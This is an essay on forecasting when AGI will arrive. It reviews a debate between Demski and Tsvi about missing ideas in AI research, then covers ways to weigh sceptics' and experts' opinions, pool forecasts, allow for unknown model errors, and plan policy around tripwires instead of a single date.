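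Demski accepted much of this as a description of the models of 2025. They explained textbook category theory well but made basic mistakes when Demski asked for something slightly new, and their proofs of new theorems usually hid a step that assumed the conclusion. They also needed far more data than people do. But Demski suspected that these faults came from small models, training that rewards answering over admitting ignorance, and a lack of effort to use less data. In the BabyLM Challenge, transformers trained on about as much language as a person encounters had reached the level of GPT-2. Tsvi took this to mean that such models do much worse than current ones. Demski answered that if transformers inherently needed vast amounts of data, they should not have reached even GPT-2's level, and that the BabyLM teams had small budgets.

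Demski also cited an experiment in which a model, trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, could sometimes write the function's code. Demski saw a little creativity in this, but Tsvi thought the model had merely attached a new label to a concept it already had. Demski worried that "creativity" was becoming a name for whatever AI can't yet do, so that no result could ever count as creative.

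Mateusz, who attended an earlier live discussion, compared Demski's side to a game of whack-a-mole. Tsvi could keep naming shortcomings and Demski could keep suggesting fixes, but after enough rounds Demski should expect more shortcomings that nobody had named. Demski replied that one missed problem in AI safety could kill everyone, whereas researchers making AI more capable can keep trying after a failure. Demski added that those researchers don't have to fix every shortcoming themselves if AI becomes good enough to take over the work.

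Tsvi agreed that AI can speed up research, but doubted that it would more than double the speed of the research that matters. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi compared research to a program that spends half its time on one step and a quarter on each of two others. Cutting the first step from 50% of the original time to 1% makes the program almost twice as fast. Cutting it further to 0.1% achieves almost nothing, because the other two steps take as long as before. Similarly, if AI writes code instantly but people still have to come up with the deep ideas, research speeds up once and then stops accelerating.

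They also disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. Tsvi argued that since we don't know how many ideas are missing, we should spread the probability over many decades, and that anyone who puts more than half of it on the next five years must know something specific. Demski thought Tsvi was also making a specific claim, that a large and difficult discovery lies ahead, and asked where it came from. Demski compared the situation to watching water rise exponentially behind a dam, from under an inch to several feet, while Tsvi kept insisting that the top was very high. Tsvi replied that the recent rise came from opening another dam upstream, the stock of human data, and that this dam was now fully open. Tsvi's own comparison was with carriages, which were pulled by one horse, then two, four and eight, before vehicles became far more powerful by means other than adding horses.

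By the end, Demski had come down to about 30%. AI would need to become a highly inventive research assistant before 2030, either after only one or two more changes as large as the last two, or through scaling alone before the money ran out around 2028. Demski wasn't sure either was plausible. Tsvi still couldn't see how to get even to 30%. People trying to build a bridge make a bridge more likely, but Tsvi would want to see a working prototype of the essential parts before predicting that they will finish within a few years.

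Demski closed by arguing that many ideas for a complete artificial mind remain untested. One professor's vision might take generations of students 30 years to build. Demski imagined that in two years, experienced programmers and mathematicians could rely on AI for most of the technical work. If they could easily build and combine every existing idea about intelligence, Demski thought there was a 30% chance that they would create strongly superhuman AI within a few more years.

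Events since then favour Demski on the points that can be checked. Much of that imagined world arrived early, at least for programmers and some mathematicians, and AI now writes long proofs that pass a computer's check of every step. But Tsvi's main claim was more about new concepts than proofs, and it remains open because a person chose the approach for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The debate also shows how much a probability estimate can depend on one unexamined step. Demski started from roughly even odds but, after patiently trying to spell out the reasons, could defend only about half that probability.

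### The sceptic's confidence

A confident "this cannot work" can be tested the same way, by asking how often sceptics would report a barrier if there were none. In the worked example, suppose sceptics report a barrier 95% of the time when there is one and 60% of the time when there isn't. Their report then lowers the forecast from 40% to about 33%. If they raised false alarms only 20% of the time, it would lower the forecast to about 20%. False alarms are probably common, since several abilities that critics said were missing appeared within a year or two.

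Tsvi's position also rests on more than ignorance. The 2023 essay gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40% to 45% chance in the 45 years after that. Taking the middle of each range, that is about 0.5% a year at first and about 0.9% a year later. Ignorance alone gives no reason to make the early years about half as likely as the later ones. Tsvi's reason is that some necessary ideas seem to be missing, but this is a positive claim about AI and needs as much evidence as the claim that nothing is missing. An estimate of 1% by 2030 requires a good deal of confidence that such ideas are missing.

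Readers pressed Tsvi to say what would count against the claim. In the debate, Tsvi listed three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those people come up with
- do insightful science on their own
- match current models with 300 times less training data

These are useful tests, though two of them depend on judgements of what is interesting or insightful. Tsvi had earlier suggested a cleaner one, in which researchers would remove every mention of angular momentum from a model's training data, then see whether the model could learn to answer questions about the concept from a few examples. When a reader predicted that a reasoning model would pass, Tsvi looked into the history of angular momentum and withdrew the test as underspecified. For instance, it was unclear whether researchers should also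 remove the mathematics that people later used to express the concept.

Tsvi's reluctance is understandable. A developer could meet the data target by training a small model on the internal workings of a large one. That would defeat the target's purpose, but a sceptic who said so would be accused of changing the test. Tsvi also notes that we often rely on judgements without precise tests, as when a court decides what a defendant intended. That is fair, but relying on such a judgement here, like the 2023 request to keep obstacles private, leaves outsiders unable to check the claim.

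One of the debate's readers gave a more specific test. This reader thought the best argument for longer timelines was that models were bad at getting things done, and pointed out that Claude had made terrible decisions when asked to run a vending-machine business. The reader said that a time horizon above 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change their mind, and that competent agents would make them at least 75% confident in short timelines. The best agents have since passed 16 hours on METR's tidy tasks but not on OpenAI's own research tasks, so the reader could reasonably remain unconvinced for now.

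### Weighing and pooling opinions

A forecast should come with a definition and a date, so that readers can't easily misunderstand it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Sometimes an outsider has to make a forecast precise. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's loosely worded prediction as one that could clearly fail, and gives that version about a 6% chance of coming true.

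It also helps to know whether a forecaster means when AGI could arrive or when it will. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's published material implied that its dates allowed for government action and other deliberate delays, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. A casual remark that AGI is "about five years away" almost certainly leaves this unclear too, since even professional forecasters have done so.

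A confident "no barrier" also deserves more weight if the person can say which obstacles they considered and why each should be overcome in time. "I considered memory, reliability and robotics, and here is how long I expect each to take" is much stronger than "I can't think of any", because it shows that the person searched. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord warns against treating the current benchmark as the last one. AI repeatedly masters a test that seemed to capture what was missing, and people then notice another layer of ability beneath it. There may be one more layer or ten, and we can't tell which from a list of today's obstacles.

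Opinions copied from other people should count less. Suppose five experts report no barrier, and each would miss a real barrier 60% of the time. If they reached their views independently, the forecast in the worked example rises from 40% to about 65%. If four of them simply trust the fifth, it rises only to 47%, the same as with one expert.

Copying is hard to detect from outside, but Demski was unusually frank about it. His median date for superintelligence was decades away after talking with Tsvi and less than ten years away after talking with Kokotajlo. The circle of people writing about this is also small. The acknowledgements of both the RAND study and the Redwood Research post thank Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, and Tsvi's essay thanks Kokotajlo and Demski. People who comment on a draft may disagree with all of it, so these acknowledgements don't prove copying. But Sarma and colleagues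 warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

The same calculation can account for incentives. If the head of an AI company would announce a clear path to AGI 90% of the time even when a barrier existed, the announcement raises the forecast only from 40% to 41%. Any accompanying measurements or arguments deserve the same scrutiny as anyone else's. People also have incentives other than money. Tsvi says openly that one purpose of the debate was to shift effort towards projects that would pay off only if AGI takes longer than ten years.

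A forecaster's record is most useful for judging predictions similar to those already scored. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that the measurable quantities in their scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% if they averaged individual predictions instead of categories. That is good evidence about how far to push back the scenario's dates for similar quantities, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research.

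Forecasters who have more than one plausible model should mix them instead of choosing one. The method of mixing can matter as much as the models. The simple average of Demski's initial 60% by 2030 and Tsvi's 1% is about 30%. Another common method, which converts each probability to odds and takes the geometric mean, gives about 11%. The simple average makes sense if one of the two is basically right about how AI works and we can't tell which. The geometric mean gives more influence to somebody who is nearly certain, so it makes sense if we think the near-certainty rests on real knowledge.

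### Allowing for unknown mistakes

Two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters have publicly adjusted the results of a model that they don't fully trust. In the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, Eli Lifland moved the model's date for Automated Coder later, partly because a shortage of data might slow progress more than the model assumes and partly to allow for undiscovered errors. Lifland had also chosen a later date than an older model did for a similar milestone. That model gave December 2028, while Lifland's median was 2030, which seemed closer to the truth in August. The new adjustment was smaller because the team had tested the new model much more thoroughly.

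Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecasts were overconfident. The model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, and Halstead cut these to 60% and 80% by judgement. The effect is the same as giving four-fifths of the weight to the model and one-fifth to a more pessimistic view, with a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. The same calculation can show how much distrust any other cut implies.

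Halstead also listed reasons why the date might come sooner, including the early results on research taste and the model's out-of-date inputs, which probably understated spending on AI. To account for bottlenecks missing from the model, Halstead added a one-in-four chance that the stage after Automated Coder takes at least six months, however fast the model runs.

Three months later, the surprise was faster progress. After METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speedup was five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. Their new dates, including Lifland's, made 2030 look far too late for a milestone that requires only coding. A model can leave out something that speeds up progress, though people usually picture unknown errors as hidden delays. An allowance for unknown errors should therefore widen a forecast in both directions,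 even if there is a good case for moving its middle later.

Kokotajlo's dates give a sense of how wide the uncertainty is. According to Sarma and colleagues, in late 2025 he moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported, his median for Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November he moved his dates earlier again. Revising in both directions is a good sign, because it suggests that he is responding to evidence instead of defending a position. But if a specialist's dates can shift by a year or more in a few months, it would be unwise to rely on a plan that works only if one of them is exactly right.

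### Planning without a single date

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as military planners treat possible wars. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. Governments should likewise prepare for several AI futures, including one in which AGI arrives within a few years, and decide in advance what would make them reconsider. The RAND study gives two examples: AI that can complete several-week software projects without help, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should lead planners to revise any plan that assumes AGI is far off.

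The software trigger may be close. If the recent pace continues, the best agents would reach a time horizon of two working weeks on METR's tasks around March 2027. But the trigger doesn't specify a success rate or a kind of project, so two officials could disagree about whether AI had met it.

Sarma and colleagues anticipate this problem. They want tripwires to prompt a review, with officials free to decide the response, instead of setting off an automatic one. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, without any large change in policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them.

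The right trigger also depends on the decision. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in the laboratory, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until the effects on employment are measurable, but governments need to build the means of delivering it years earlier. Some investments, such as expertise in testing AI systems, are useful no matter when AGI arrives. Others make sense only on a particular timeline, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to say so when they choose them. Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from new competitors and keep researchers from pursuing inventions, a loss nobody can count.

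This approach may be too slow if AGI comes very soon. A government that waits for a trigger, holds a review and then acts may need several years, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines.

Another objection is that scenarios can't fully replace probabilities. A planner with a limited budget can't prepare equally for everything, and calling a scenario "plausible" involves a rough judgement of its probability. Someone choosing between a one-year project and a five-year project needs to know how likely AGI is to make the longer one pointless. Ord, whose 80% range for transformative AI runs from about three years to more than a hundred, thinks a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value this way.

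The probability often doesn't have to be precise, however. Let p be the chance that AI arrives first and makes the five-year project worthless, and let V be how many times more valuable it would otherwise be than the one-year project. If the one-year project is safe, the longer one is the better choice whenever

$$V(1-p) > 1$$

If p is 50%, the five-year project needs to be only twice as valuable. If it would be ten times as valuable, it is the better choice for any p below 90%, so Demski and Tsvi could both choose it despite their disagreement. If it would be 1.5 times as valuable, it is the better choice only for p below about 33%, and the difference between their forecasts matters a great deal.

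Even a correct forecast can lead to bad decisions if everyone uses it in the same way. Tsvi points out that if every funder agrees that AGI will probably come within ten years, each will pay for the projects that help most in that case. A project that would take thirty years to produce results then gets no money, although their shared forecast may still leave a substantial chance that the world will need it. Ord's answer is to divide the work so that somebody prepares for each plausible date.
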